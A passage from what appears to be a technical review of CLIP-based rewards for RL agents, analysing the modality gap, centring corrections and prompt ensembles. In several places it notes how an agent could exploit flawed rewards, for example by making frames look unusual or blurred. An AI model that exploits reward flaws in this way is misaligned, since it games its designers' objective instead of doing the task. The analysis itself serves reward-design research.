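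Sharma and Saxena confirm that the gap between the means is stable. In 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, the direction along which the pooled image and text embeddings vary most accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the means. This direction also hardly changed from one dataset to another. The high percentages are not very surprising, because the difference between two means is always a single vector, and two distant groups of embeddings naturally vary most along the line between them. The stability is more useful because it suggests that a gap measured on one collection of pictures will be roughly right for another, although none of the datasets consisted of frames from a robot simulator.

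Schrodi and colleagues describe the gap in terms of coordinates, the individual numbers that make up an embedding. In CLIP ViT-B/16 and a similar model, SigLIP, most coordinates had nearly the same mean for images and text, but a few had very different means. Two of these were enough to separate the modalities perfectly. This is compatible with a single gap vector that has large entries in those coordinates. How many coordinates the gap occupies doesn't matter for a similarity reward, because rotating all the embeddings together could spread the gap over every coordinate without changing any cosine.

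Those coordinates also varied a lot within one modality and very little in the other. The two clouds therefore differ in shape as well as position, and subtracting a mean changes only the position. Setting the coordinates to zero doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes useful variation along with the offset. When Schrodi and colleagues zeroed them and rescaled the embeddings, accuracy dropped sharply and only partly recovered as they removed more coordinates.

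They also found that the clouds are arranged differently. For each class in several image collections, they ranked the other classes by closeness, once using image embeddings and once using text embeddings, and counted how many pairs of classes the two rankings put in opposite order. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, CLIP's rankings disagreed on 34% of the pairs. For larger sets of classes the figure was about 50%, the same as for two unrelated rankings. The count probably exaggerates the problem, because it gives as much weight to the order of two very distant classes as to the order of two close neighbours. But shifting a whole cloud leaves the distances within it unchanged, so no single offset can make the two arrangements agree.

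The gap consists of a fairly stable vector between the means of the image and text embeddings, and differences in shape and arrangement that the vector doesn't capture. Centring can remove only the distance between the means.

### Gap size and accuracy

The evidence that a smaller gap makes a better model is mixed. Liang and colleagues shifted the embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/16 to change its gap and measured accuracy on five classification tasks. A wider gap was best on three tasks and a narrower gap on the other two. The largest gain was 2.4 percentage points, for satellite images with a narrower gap, and the other gains were all below one point. The small gains mean little because the paper reports the best gap for each dataset from a set that includes the original gap, so the reported accuracy could not be lower than the original.

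Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret, because the size of the gap is confounded with other model properties. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with larger gaps tended to be slightly more accurate. But properties such as model size and embedding size were more strongly related to accuracy, and after controlling for these, smaller gaps went with better accuracy.

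Mager and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed only the training. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on MSCOCO in several ways and then tested it on ImageNet without further training:

| Training method | Gap | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 15.5% |
| Extra terms that spread and align the embeddings | 0.12 | 43.6% |
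| 1% of competitors from the same modality | 0.12 | 54.0% |
| 5% of competitors from the same modality | 0.08 | 50.7% |
| 50% of competitors from the same modality | 0.05 | 46.3% |

The model with the smallest gap performed worst by far, and two models with the same gap scored more than ten points apart. The way training closes the gap evidently matters more than the size of the reduction.

*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a grid of 30 CLIP models with encoders of different sizes. For most image encoders, accuracy on new tasks first rose and then fell as the text encoder grew. With a mid-sized image encoder, replacing a text encoder of 37 million parameters with one of 145 million lowered average accuracy from 38.4% to 37.6% over three training runs. The gap mostly shrank as either encoder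 grew, with a small increase at the largest text encoders for the two largest image encoders, so it did not follow the same pattern as accuracy. Char and colleagues conclude that the gap may not be enough to explain accuracy.

Two other measurements, how evenly the image embeddings spread over the space and the average squared distance between matching pairs, together explained 81% of the variation in accuracy among models left out of the fit. The squared distance includes both the gap between the means and the pair-to-pair differences that the gap leaves out.

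## What the modality gap does to a reward, and what closing it changes

The modality gap mostly does not corrupt a similarity reward that uses a single fixed goal prompt, even though it helps keep the cosine between a matching image and caption down to about 0.30. The papers on the gap do not include this analysis for rewards, so the algebra that follows is a new derivation, not a published result.

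### One prompt, one constant

Write μ_I for the mean image embedding and μ_T for the mean text embedding, so that the gap vector h is μ_I − μ_T. Now subtract any fixed vector v from every image embedding. The reward becomes

(s − v)·g = s·g − v·g

and v·g is the same number for every frame. The ranking of the frames stays the same, and so do the differences between their rewards. This holds for the gap vector too, whatever its length or direction.

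The offset can still be large. The cosines reported for CLIP in the previous section imply that a typical caption has a dot product of about 0.15 with μ_I and 0.51 with μ_T, which makes h·g about −0.36. Moving the images across the gap would therefore raise every reward by about 0.36, for example from 0.30 to 0.66. In the humanoid runs, this would add about 7 to each return without giving the agent any new information.

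The closest published result is a theorem in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026), which shows that shifting all the embeddings of one modality along a vector orthogonal to their variation preserves nearest neighbours across the modalities. The theorem requires orthogonality because it compares distances, and a shift can change the embeddings' lengths by different amounts. A plain dot product doesn't depend on those lengths in the same way, so the shift can be along any vector.

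### When the offset matters

The offset h·g differs between prompts, so it affects any reward that compares prompts, such as the softmax over rival app names on the Android phone. In Sharma and Saxena's experiment, such differences changed 27% of the predictions. A reward that uses a new goal prompt for each stage of a task would also jump by a different amount at each switch.

Comparing items from different modalities is even riskier. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced a growing share of a collection of text documents with screenshots of the same text. They then searched it with text queries and measured the quality of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1. CLIP scored 0.22 when the collection was all text, 0.02 when it was 99% screenshots and 0.36 when it was all screenshots. At 99%, the few remaining text documents crowded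 out the relevant screenshots. An agent with one text goal avoids this problem because all its frames are images, as in the all-screenshot collection. But if a designer gave some goals as sentences and others as pictures, the picture goals would tend to give higher rewards for the same progress.

Fixed thresholds also depend on the offset. A bonus that starts at a similarity of 0.5 might never apply with raw CLIP scores, but might apply in almost every frame once scores rise by 0.36. A threshold set from the agent's own scores, such as the 97% mark in *MARVL*, avoids this problem because it moves with the offset.

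If the agent can end an episode, an extra 0.36 of reward per step gives it an incentive to keep going. Subtracting μ_I makes the average reward zero over the images used to compute μ_I, so an agent stuck among below-average frames would gain by ending the episode. With fixed-length episodes, a reward near zero may speed up learning, as Naik and colleagues found for other tasks, but subtracting a constant from the reward would have the same effect without changing the embeddings.

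The offset also affects a network trained on one modality and then applied to the other. *TextME* (2026) trains projection networks on centred text embeddings so that they can later accept centred embeddings from other modalities. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) reports that the gap significantly affects caption quality when a captioning system trains on text and runs on images. A reward network trained on written descriptions of states and then applied to rendered frames would face the same problem, but a reward computed as a dot product with a goal prompt involves no such network.

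### Centring the images and rescaling them

Most gap corrections rescale the embeddings to length one after shifting them. For images, this step can change the ranking. With the mean subtracted, the reward is

r = (s·g − μ_I·g) / ‖s − μ_I‖

The numerator is the raw reward minus a constant, but the denominator differs from frame to frame. The denominator's square is 1 − 2 s·μ_I + ‖μ_I‖², so it is small for a typical image, which lies close to the mean. Dividing by it therefore enlarges the scores of typical images more than those of unusual ones.

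Suppose ‖μ_I‖² = 0.80 and μ_I·g = 0.20. An ordinary frame has a raw reward of 0.24 and a dot product of 0.85 with the mean. An unusual frame has a raw reward of 0.26 and a dot product of 0.70 with the mean.

| Frame | Raw reward | Reward after subtracting the mean | Distance from the mean | Reward after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.316 | 0.126 |
| Unusual | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.632 | 0.095 |

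Subtracting the mean keeps the unusual frame ahead by 0.02, but rescaling puts the ordinary frame ahead. If the unusual frame shows the robot kneeling for the first time, that ranking is wrong. Below the mean, rescaling favours unusual frames instead. Two frames that both score 0.02 below the mean end up at −0.063 if ordinary and −0.032 if unusual. Rescaling has in effect made the direction of the mean image a spurious direction, so an agent whose frames score below the mean can raise its reward by making them look unusual.

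The size of this effect depends on how alike the images are. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (Restrepo, Martins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mean CLIP image embedding has a length of 0.69 for everyday photographs from COCO-QA, 0.97 for chest X-rays and 0.99 for retinal photographs. These lengths imply that centring and rescaling would stretch a typical deviation from the mean by a factor of about 1.4 for the everyday photographs, 4 for the X-rays and 6 for the retinal photographs. In this respect, frames from one simulator with one camera probably resemble the medical collections more than the everyday photographs.

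The choice of mean can reduce the problem. Li and colleagues average 10,000 images from several general collections. Frames of one robot on one floor may all be about the same distance from such a mean, in which case rescaling hardly reorders them. A mean taken from the agent's own frames lies in the middle of them, so their relative distances from it vary more. That mean also goes out of date as the policy changes, and updating it during training would change the reward for the same frame.

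### The average caption as a baseline prompt

Centring the text has a different effect, because the vector it removes multiplies the image:

s·(g − μ_T) = s·g − s·μ_T

The last term is the frame's average similarity to all the captions that went into μ_T. Text centring is therefore the subtraction method with the mean caption embedding in place of a baseline prompt. Rescaling the centred prompt to length one divides every reward by the same number, so the ranking of frames doesn't change.

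This restores some of the cancellation that makes CLIP work as a classifier, because anything that raises the similarity to every caption equally drops out. A baseline such as "a humanoid robot" has the same effect, and it also cancels features that make the robot itself easier to recognise, which the average web caption mostly does not cancel. But using the average caption does not require deciding what counts as the opposite or absence of a goal.

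Subtracting a mean requires choosing which captions to average. Li and colleagues use separate means for search queries and documents because queries are shorter and worded differently. They compute another mean for a collection with particularly short queries. A four-word goal prompt may likewise need an average over short captions. If the average came from long news captions, the subtraction would also remove features associated with that style of writing.

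Centring both modalities gives the reward (s − μ_I)·(g − μ_T), which differs from the text-centred reward only by a constant. Any further change in the ranking comes from rescaling the image embeddings.

Another common correction moves both modalities towards each other by half the gap. Before rescaling, the reward is then

(s − ½h)·(g + ½h) = s·g + ½ s·h − constant

so the agent earns extra when its frame lies further along the gap vector, away from the text. This is the opposite of what one would expect from closing the gap, and it happens because the prompt has moved towards the images. Moving only the images would have avoided it. If all the frames had the same position along h, the extra term would be constant, but the images in Zhang and colleagues' measurements varied along the gap at least as much as along a typical direction.

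### How the gap interacts with baseline projection

Full projection scores a frame by its position q on the line through the two prompts, where q is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal. In terms of the similarity difference Δ = s·d,

q = ½ + Δ / (2(1 − g·b))

and the slope of the reward with respect to Δ is 1 − q. Subtracting the gap vector from every image changes Δ by −h·d. If h is orthogonal to d, nothing changes, and the gap has no effect on the projected reward. Otherwise every frame moves along the line by the same amount, and since the slope depends on q, the reward becomes steeper or flatter.

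If g·b = 0.90, the gap has length 0.82 and the cosine between h and d is 0.1, then h·d is about 0.037, and removing the gap moves every frame by 18% of the distance between the prompts. Image A from the earlier worked example is at q = 0.65, where the slope is 0.35. It moves to 0.47 or 0.83, depending on the sign of the cosine, and the slope becomes 0.53 or 0.17. In the second case, any frame that started beyond 0.82 overshoots the goal prompt, and further progress lowers its reward. The problem is worse when the prompts are closer, since at g·b = 0.99 the same cosine moves every frame by 58% of the distance.

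Removing the gap affects the other two-prompt methods differently. It changes the subtraction reward only by a constant, but a softmax with a temperature of 0.01 is very sensitive. A shift of 0.037 raises a frame's probability from 0.50 to about 0.98, where better frames can hardly score higher. Removing the gap could therefore flatten a softmax reward that worked well before.

Partial projection also depends on the length of the image embedding, because its formula measures a distance. If the images have shifted by v without rescaling, the formula at α = 0 gives s·g + s·v plus a constant. The shift did no harm to the dot product, but here it makes the reward depend on a spurious direction, v. When v is perpendicular to the line through the prompts, projection multiplies the extra term s·v by (1 − α)².

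Centring the text leaves d unchanged, because μ_T cancels in (g − μ_T) − (b − μ_T), but rescaling the centred prompts does have an effect, which may be useful. If both prompts have a dot product of 0.51 with μ_T and ‖μ_T‖² is also 0.51, centring lowers their cosine from 0.90 to about 0.80. After rescaling, the turning point moves from Δ = 0.10 to about 0.14, measured on the original scale, so Δ can grow further before the reward starts to fall.

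### Experiments on closing the gap

None of the papers discussed here trains an agent with and without a gap correction. Their experiments use fixed embeddings for prediction, classification or search, and their relevance to a reward depends on what each task compares.

Restrepo and colleagues studied how closing the modality gap affects predictions made from an image and a text together. They used frozen embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP and two medical models on four medical and four everyday datasets. They moved the two modalities towards each other in ten steps, as Liang and colleagues had done, and rescaled the shifted embeddings. They then joined each image embedding to its text embedding and trained a linear classifier on the pair, with five random seeds per setting. Closing part of the gap consistently improved the predictions. Closing all of it sometimes led to slight dips in performance,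 particularly for the medical models on two sets of retinal photographs.

They suggest that full closure removes information specific to each modality. The shift alone can't do that, because a linear classifier with the usual constant term can undo any fixed shift of its inputs. Both the dips and the gains must come from the rescaling or from how the classifier was trained, so this study provides little evidence about whether the gap itself is harmful. The study also doesn't score images by their similarity to a text.

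In classification, a shift can substantially reduce accuracy. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of shift to CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten image collections. A small shift tended to help, but moving each modality by half the gap lowered accuracy by an average of 15.1 percentage points compared with no shift, and concentrated the predictions in a few classes. At the worst settings, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong, and on average 67% of these in each collection went to five classes.

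Sato and colleagues trace this to the term −½ h·t, where t is the caption embedding of a class. It gives some classes a higher score for every image. Classes with a larger value of this term gained more predictions in all ten collections, and subtracting the term recovered part of the lost accuracy in most of them. A reward with one goal prompt doesn't have this problem, because the term is then a constant. The term ½ s·h does affect such a reward, but a classification test can't detect it because it is the same for all classes of a given image.

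The two kinds of centring likewise swap roles when a classifier compares captions for one image. Centring the images then changes the order of the captions, while centring the text subtracts a constant from every score, apart from rescaling. In Sato and colleagues' tests, the change in accuracy from centring both ranged from −4.2 points on flowers to +4.1 points on satellite images. With the generic template "a photo of a …", the gain on satellite images was 15.3 points. These mixed results mainly concern image centring and the rescaling of captions, neither of which affects the ranking of frames for one prompt.

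Searching for images with a text query is much closer to a reward, since it ranks many images against one sentence. *TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested 24 CLIP models on MSCOCO. Its score is the sum of six percentages, which measure how often the right match appears in the top one, five or ten results when searching from text to images and from images to text. Centring each modality lowered the total by 20.2 on average, or more than three points per percentage. Removing the direction of the gap and the direction of the common mean lowered it by 48.6, and every model got worse. Because the total combines both kinds of search, it doesn't show how much of the loss came from text queries.

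Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that centring gave large gains in collections that mixed texts, images and documents containing both. On the MSCOCO part of their benchmark, it raised the score of a CLIP ViT-B/16 model from 0.388 to 0.636. Most of that improvement probably comes from removing the advantage of text over images, which doesn't arise when every candidate is a frame.

Chowers and colleagues found a different benefit when they moved the text embeddings towards the images, using only the part of the gap orthogonal to the variation among the texts. Accuracy stayed the same, as their theorem predicts, but the models changed their answers less often when random noise or coarse rounding disturbed the embeddings. This wouldn't protect a reward from noise in its one prompt. If a disturbance e changes g to g + e, the difference between two frames' rewards changes by (s − s′)·e, and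 shifting both frames by the same vector leaves s − s′ unchanged.

Search can also improve without a smaller gap. Alomari and colleagues looked for directions in which images and captions agree more on hard negatives, the wrong matches with the highest scores, than on correct matches. The two worst directions closely matched the common mean and the gap. Shrinking both by 10%, instead of removing them, improved all 24 models, by 7.8 on average. Their full method shrinks a quarter of the directions by 10% and then makes a smaller second correction. It raised the test score by 16.8 on average across 21 models, while the median gap size changed by only 0.1%. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also distinguishes closing the gap from improving search, since a correction based on means gave better search results than one that matched the two distributions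 more completely.

Part of the improvement in *TowerBridge* came from less frequently returning hubs, photographs that rank first for many captions they don't match. The median share of failed text queries that returned a hub fell from 28% to 19%. A hub corresponds to a frame that earns a high reward whatever the prompt, so the result is directly relevant to spurious directions.

A version of the method that changes only the text embeddings kept nearly all of the gain, 15.8 compared with 16.6 for the full method across 18 models. For a reward, this version would replace g with a corrected prompt Mg, where M is a fixed matrix, and leave the frames unchanged. But M is learned from 25,000 labelled pairs of everyday photographs and captions. The hard negatives for a kneeling robot are near misses such as a crouch, and M may not shrink the directions that cause the two to be confused.

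## Averaging over prompt templates

A prompt ensemble replaces the embedding of a single goal prompt with the average embedding of several wordings of the same goal. Like the last of the search corrections, it changes only the text embedding, but it needs no labelled pictures. Radford and colleagues proposed the method in 2021 for classifying photographs with CLIP, and nearly all the evidence for it still comes from classification.

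### The procedure

The designer first writes the goal in K wordings, usually by putting one phrase, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", into K prompt templates, such as "a photo of {}" and "a rendering of {}". The text encoder turns each wording into an embedding g_k of length one. The designer then averages these embeddings and rescales the result to length one:

ḡ = (1/K) Σ_k g_k, then ĝ = ḡ / ‖ḡ‖

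The reward for a frame with embedding s is s·ĝ. All the extra computation happens once, before training, so scoring a frame takes no more computation than it does with one prompt. Radford and colleagues give this as their reason for averaging embeddings instead of probabilities.

Multiplying out the reward gives

s·ĝ = (1/‖ḡ‖) · (1/K) Σ_k s·g_k

The right-hand side is the average of the K single-prompt rewards, multiplied by a positive number that is the same for every frame. For a single goal, averaging the embeddings therefore ranks frames in the same order as averaging the scores. The multiplier is usually close to one. If the average cosine between different wordings is c, then ‖ḡ‖² = (1 + (K − 1)c)/K. With eight wordings and c = 0.90, the multiplier raises every reward by about 5%.

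The equivalence can fail when there are several goals or classes, because each has its own ‖ḡ‖. It also fails if a softmax or threshold is applied before averaging. Some models, such as *FILIP* (2021), have to average the scores. *FILIP* keeps a separate vector for each token (roughly each word), and wordings with different structures have no matching vectors to average.

### What averaging removes

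As an approximation, write the embedding of wording k as a sum of three parts:

g_k = a + m + e_k

Here a is the goal content, which separates kneeling from other things the robot might do. The common part m is whatever else all the wordings share, such as the words "humanoid robot" or the general style of a caption. The peculiar part e_k belongs to one wording, like the pull towards photographic realism that "a photo of" may add. Any effect that persists on average over all the wordings the designer might have chosen counts as part of m, so the peculiar parts average to zero over that larger set. The ensemble's embedding before rescaling is

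ḡ = a + m + (1/K) Σ_k e_k

When two frames, s and s′, show the same progress, the peculiar part of wording k adds an error of (s′ − s)·e_k to the difference in their rewards. If these errors are independent and have variance v across wordings, their average over K wordings has variance v/K, so four wordings halve the typical error and sixteen cut it to a quarter. The error from the common part, (s′ − s)·m, does not shrink as the designer adds wordings.

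The variance here comes from the choice of wordings, not from fluctuations during training. Once the designer fixes the wordings, the remaining error is the same in every episode, and an agent can learn to exploit it.

Near-copies help much less than independent wordings. If the errors of any two wordings have correlation r, the variance of their average is

v·[r + (1 − r)/K]

which never falls below r·v. Templates such as "a photo of a {}" and "a photo of the {}" might have a correlation of 0.8. Eighty of them would reduce the variance only to about 0.80v, as much as 1.25 independent wordings would. Near-copies also tilt a mixed list. If six of eight templates begin with "a photo of", the photographic pull keeps three quarters of its strength.

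Templates with opposite wordings could work better than independently worded ones. *IDEA* (2022), a paper on training image-text models, includes templates for a bright photo and a dark photo, and for a clean object and a dirty one. If the brightness components of the bright and dark embeddings pointed in opposite directions, averaging just those two templates (K = 2) would cancel them. But CLIP may not place the two embeddings symmetrically around a neutral wording, so a designer would have to check.

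This example uses invented numbers and two frames like the earlier images A and B. A is a plain render of the robot kneeling, and B is a more photographic frame of it standing. All four wordings name a humanoid robot, which B shows more clearly, so the part the wordings share favours B.

| Template | Goal content | Common part | Peculiar part | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of {}" | 0.015 | −0.010 | −0.016 | −0.011 |
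| "a picture of {}" | 0.015 | −0.010 | −0.008 | −0.003 |
| "a rendering of {}" | 0.015 | −0.010 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| "a screenshot of {}" | 0.015 | −0.010 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Average of the four | 0.015 | −0.010 | −0.001 | 0.004 |

Two of the templates rank the standing robot first, while the average correctly ranks the kneeling one first. Averaging protects the designer from an unlucky choice of template, though "a rendering of {}" alone would have done better. With a common part of −0.020, the average would rank B first by 0.006, and averaging over infinitely many templates would still leave B ahead by 0.005.

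### Using the same templates for goal and baseline

Baseline projection, which scores a frame along the line between the goal and baseline embeddings, can remove the common part that averaging leaves. The two methods fit together best when the goal and the baseline use the same templates. Part of what a template adds is then the same whichever phrase fills the slot. Call this part e_k, and write f_k and f′_k for the parts that depend on the combination of template and phrase:

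g_k = a + m + e_k + f_k

b_k = a′ + m + e_k + f′_k

where a′ is the content of the baseline phrase. Averaging each set and subtracting gives

ḡ − b̄ = (a − a′) + (1/K) Σ_k (f_k − f′_k)

Both m and e_k cancel exactly even with a single template, so averaging reduces only the combination effects. For instance, "a screenshot of" might suggest a video game more strongly in a prompt about a kneeling robot than in one that mentions only a robot.

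Suppose subtraction leaves a quarter of each peculiar part listed in the table, and the baseline phrase fits both frames equally well. A's lead in the similarity difference is then between 0.011 and 0.018 for each template, and just under 0.015 for the average. All four templates give the right ranking, so the ensemble has less to fix. If the designer used unrelated templates for the goal and the baseline, the peculiar parts would not cancel, and their variances would add up to 2v/K.

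Full projection also depends on how close the averaged goal and baseline prompts are. Suppose there are eight templates, and the cosine is 0.90 between any two goal wordings, between any two baseline wordings, and between the goal and baseline in the same template. If the difference between goal and baseline has the same direction in every template, averaging and rescaling move the turning point, beyond which a better match lowers the reward, only from 0.10 to 0.11. If the eight directions are unrelated, the differences mostly cancel in the average, so the two averaged prompts almost coincide and the turning point falls to about 0.014. The designer can detect this by computing the cosine between the averaged goal and the averaged baseline.

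### The ImageNet figures

The results that made ensembles standard are several years old and concern a model from 2021. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP ViT-B/16 classified 64.18% of ImageNet photographs correctly with the class name alone, 66.92% with "A photo of {}", and 68.57% with an average over 80 hand-written templates. The single template added 2.7 percentage points and the ensemble another 1.7. Radford and colleagues reported a similar total gain of almost five points in 2021, but attributed 3.5 of them to the ensemble.

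Averaging may not account for all of the ensemble's gain. Allingham and colleagues point out that people had tuned the 80 templates by hand on labelled images, so part of the gain comes from selecting good wordings. To test averaging without that selection, they pooled 247 templates that other researchers had written for many different datasets and weighted them equally. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 in their runs, which differs slightly from the figures above. The last column shows results for an automatic selection method.

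| Dataset | "A photo of {}" | Hand-written for the dataset | Pool of 247, equal weights | Pool, automatic selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.4% | 68.3% | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| Flowers | 66.8% | 71.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% |
| Pets | 87.7% | 88.9% | 80.9% | 88.7% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 47.9% | 51.6% | 54.6% | 53.8% |

Averaging all the templates scored three points lower than using one plain template on flowers, and seven points lower on pets. In the three-part model, adding unsuitable templates shifts m towards sketches, satellite photographs and whatever else those templates describe. Averaging over more of them reduces the random error but doesn't remove this shift.

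Other tests also show that results depend on the choice of templates. *IDEA* dropped the ensemble on a pet dataset and a texture dataset because its general-purpose templates lowered accuracy on both. Allingham and colleagues found gains on these two datasets with templates written for them, such as "a photo of a {} texture". In *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Image Embedding Balancing* (2024), which labels each pixel rather than the whole image, averaging 14 templates slightly raised the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 29.1% to 30.0%. That system also used the averaged embeddings during training, so the result does not isolate their effect on a frozen model.

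### Weighting the templates automatically

Allingham and colleagues developed their method to select templates without labelled images. For each template, they compute each image's similarity to every class and keep the highest value, assuming that a suitable template gives confident matches. They score the template by averaging these values over the images.

The uncorrected score favours templates with common words. On ImageNet, the top ten included "a example of a person practicing {}", although most of the classes aren't about people. Allingham and colleagues suggest that this happens because words like "person" are frequent in web captions and give high similarities to almost any image, and because people often appear in the test pictures whatever the class. They correct for this by subtracting each prompt's average similarity over 20,000 web images and over the test images. A softmax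 then turns the corrected scores into weights, so that the many poor templates don't collectively outweigh the good ones. Another version keeps only templates whose scores stand out from the rest.

The weighted version averaged 67.4% over 16 datasets, compared with 66.1% for equal weights and 67.3% for the hand-written sets. Selection reached 67.7%, but Allingham and colleagues chose its cut-offs by comparing accuracy on the datasets, so it used labels indirectly.

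The method would not transfer well to a reward with one goal. Without other classes, the highest similarity is the similarity to the goal, so the score measures how well a wording describes the agent's frames in general. "A humanoid robot kneeling on a grey floor" could get a large weight because the floor is grey in every frame. A useful weight would depend on how well a wording separates kneeling frames from the others, which again requires labels.

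### Templates that bias the result

A template can also help on average while harming particular images or classes. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared bare class names with "a photo of a {}" on 11 datasets. The template raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 64.0%, but 4.9% of the images changed from correctly to incorrectly classified. Among the satellite images, 9.8% changed this way, and accuracy on that dataset fell by four points.

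They also measured how similar each image was to the template without a class name. Images that resembled this empty template scored higher with every class name. An equal rise for all classes doesn't change which class a classifier picks, but it can increase a reward without the image matching the class name any better.

Zhang and colleagues grouped the satellite images by similarity to the empty template and found a correlation of 0.9 between similarity and accuracy. Typical, clear images might be both easier to classify and closer to the template, so this doesn't prove that the template caused the errors. Grouping also tends to raise a correlation because it averages away the differences between single images. Zhang and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear.

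To remove the bias, they fill the template with words for emptiness, producing prompts such as "a photo of nothing". They asked GPT-4 for 100 such words and kept the 25 most similar to the class names. They then adjusted CLIP's encoders until each empty prompt was about equally similar to all images, and kept this requirement while training on a few labelled examples per class. This method changes the model. A version for frozen embeddings would use the average of the empty prompts as the baseline in the subtraction method. That should cancel the template's effect but not the effect of the words "humanoid robot", whereas the baseline "a photo of a humanoid robot" would cancel both.

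*Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) examines the classes with the lowest accuracy. With CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the ensemble raised overall accuracy from 66.8% to 68.2%, but accuracy on the worst ten classes fell from 3.2% to 1.2%. The worst ten classes may differ with and without the ensemble, and with a larger CLIP model their accuracy rose slightly, from 2.8% to 3.2%. Still, an agent's reward depends on a single goal. If CLIP recognises that goal badly, as it does the crossed arms in the humanoid experiments, an average gain over a thousand classes is little evidence that the ensemble will help. Shao and colleagues also note that a template such as "satellite photo of a {}" biases an ensemble on ImageNet, where satellite photographs are rare.

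### Random words

If averaging works by cancelling the peculiarities of individual wordings, the words added to a prompt need not mean anything. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests this with WaffleCLIP, which appends random words or random characters to the usual prompt, for example "A photo of a waffle, which has foot loud", and averages 30 such prompts per class. The paper compares this with 30 templates drawn at random from Radford and colleagues' hand-written ones, and with descriptions written by GPT-3, such as "which has a round shape". The figures are averages over 11 datasets for CLIP ViT-B/32.

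| Prompts for each class | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One template | 55.0% |
| 30 hand-written templates | 55.6% |
| GPT-3 descriptions | 56.1% |
| 30 random additions | 56.3% |

Random additions did at least as well as the meaningful ones. The differences are small compared with the variation between random draws (about 0.4 points), so the ranking of the last three rows is uncertain. Still, the result shows that a gain from an ensemble is not evidence that CLIP used the meaning of the added words.

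Adding random noise directly to the text embedding did not help. According to the three-part model, this is because the noise averages out and leaves the original embedding, including its peculiar part. Changing the text makes the encoder produce a different peculiar part each time, and averaging can cancel these out.

Roth and colleagues also tried scoring each class by its best-matching GPT-3 description instead of the average. Accuracy fell to 54.7%, below that of the single template. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports a similar result on ImageNet, where classifying by the nearest of 8,000 text embeddings, eight per class, was less accurate than using the average of each class's eight. Taking the maximum would be riskier still for a reward, because the agent would need to find only one wording that gives its frame too high a score.

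Adding context to one prompt can raise accuracy more than using many templates. On the satellite images, describing the classes as kinds of land use in a single prompt raised CLIP's accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%, whereas the 30 hand-written templates reached 45.8%. Some class names in that dataset, such as "Residential", are hard to interpret without context. The equivalent for a robot would be a clearer goal sentence, which changes the goal content a instead of averaging away e_k.

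### From choosing classes to ranking frames

None of the reward studies discussed here compares training an agent on one wording with training it on the average of several. Rocamonde and colleagues described each pose in a single sentence and did little prompt engineering. When the results for three poses fell short, further work on the prompts did not improve them much. *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which trains agents on feedback from a larger vision-language model, also tests a CLIP reward for comparison, using one fixed description per task. For CartPole it reuses Rocamonde and colleagues' sentence because it had already worked.

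The closest experiment, in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents on an emulated Android phone with four templates: "Open [TASK]", "Open the [TASK] app", "Screenshot of [TASK]" and "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android". The agents' true success differed markedly, and the more descriptive and specific templates did better. The paper suggests that a description of the finished state works better than a command because CLIP's training captions describe how things look.

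Wording clearly affects a trained agent, but this experiment doesn't support averaging. The templates seem to differ in how much they convey about the goal, as well as in their random peculiarities. An equal average would give "Open [TASK]" as much weight as the best template and could do worse than the best one alone. Averaging is more attractive when the designer can't tell which wording is best.

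The gains in classification are also a poor guide to the gains for a reward, because classification cancels errors that remain in a raw reward. A classifier uses the same templates for all its classes, so the common part m and the template's own effect e_k drop out, just as they do when a baseline is subtracted. Apart from rescaling, any improvement from averaging must then come from the combination effects f_k. In a raw reward, m and e_k both remain. Averaging might help a reward more than it helps a classifier, by shrinking e_k, or it might hardly matter because m is much larger. Accuracy figures don't show which is the case, and two template lists with identical accuracy can give very different rewards.

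The standard templates also suit varied photographs better than frames from one simulator. A classifier may be given a sketch, a toy or a blurred picture of a dog, and templates that mention these help it recognise the dog. The simulator always renders the robot in the same style. Including "a blurry photo of {}" in the robot's goal could reward it for moving so fast that the frame blurs.

A designer can check whether the wordings disagree by scoring the same recorded frames with each one. If all the wordings rank the frames in nearly the same order, averaging will remove little error. But the ranking could still be wrong, because the wordings may all share the same error.

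### Averaging over camera views

Averaging can reduce errors on the image side too. Ateş and colleagues render each moment of their cube-lifting task from six fixed cameras, score every view and take the mean. If they had used the raw similarity, the result for V views would be

(1/V) Σ_v s_v·g = s̄·g

where s̄ is the average of the image embeddings. Errors that affect one view, as when the gripper hides the cube from a single camera, shrink to a sixth of their size in the mean. Errors that all views share remain, including the effect of lighting, and so do all errors in the prompt. View averaging and prompt ensembles therefore complement each other, and a designer who used both would score each moment by s̄·ḡ.

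Using several cameras also helps less when their views are similar. Two of the six cameras, one wide and one close-up, view the scene from almost the same horizontal direction (132 and 135 degrees), so an arm that hides the cube from one may well hide it from the other.

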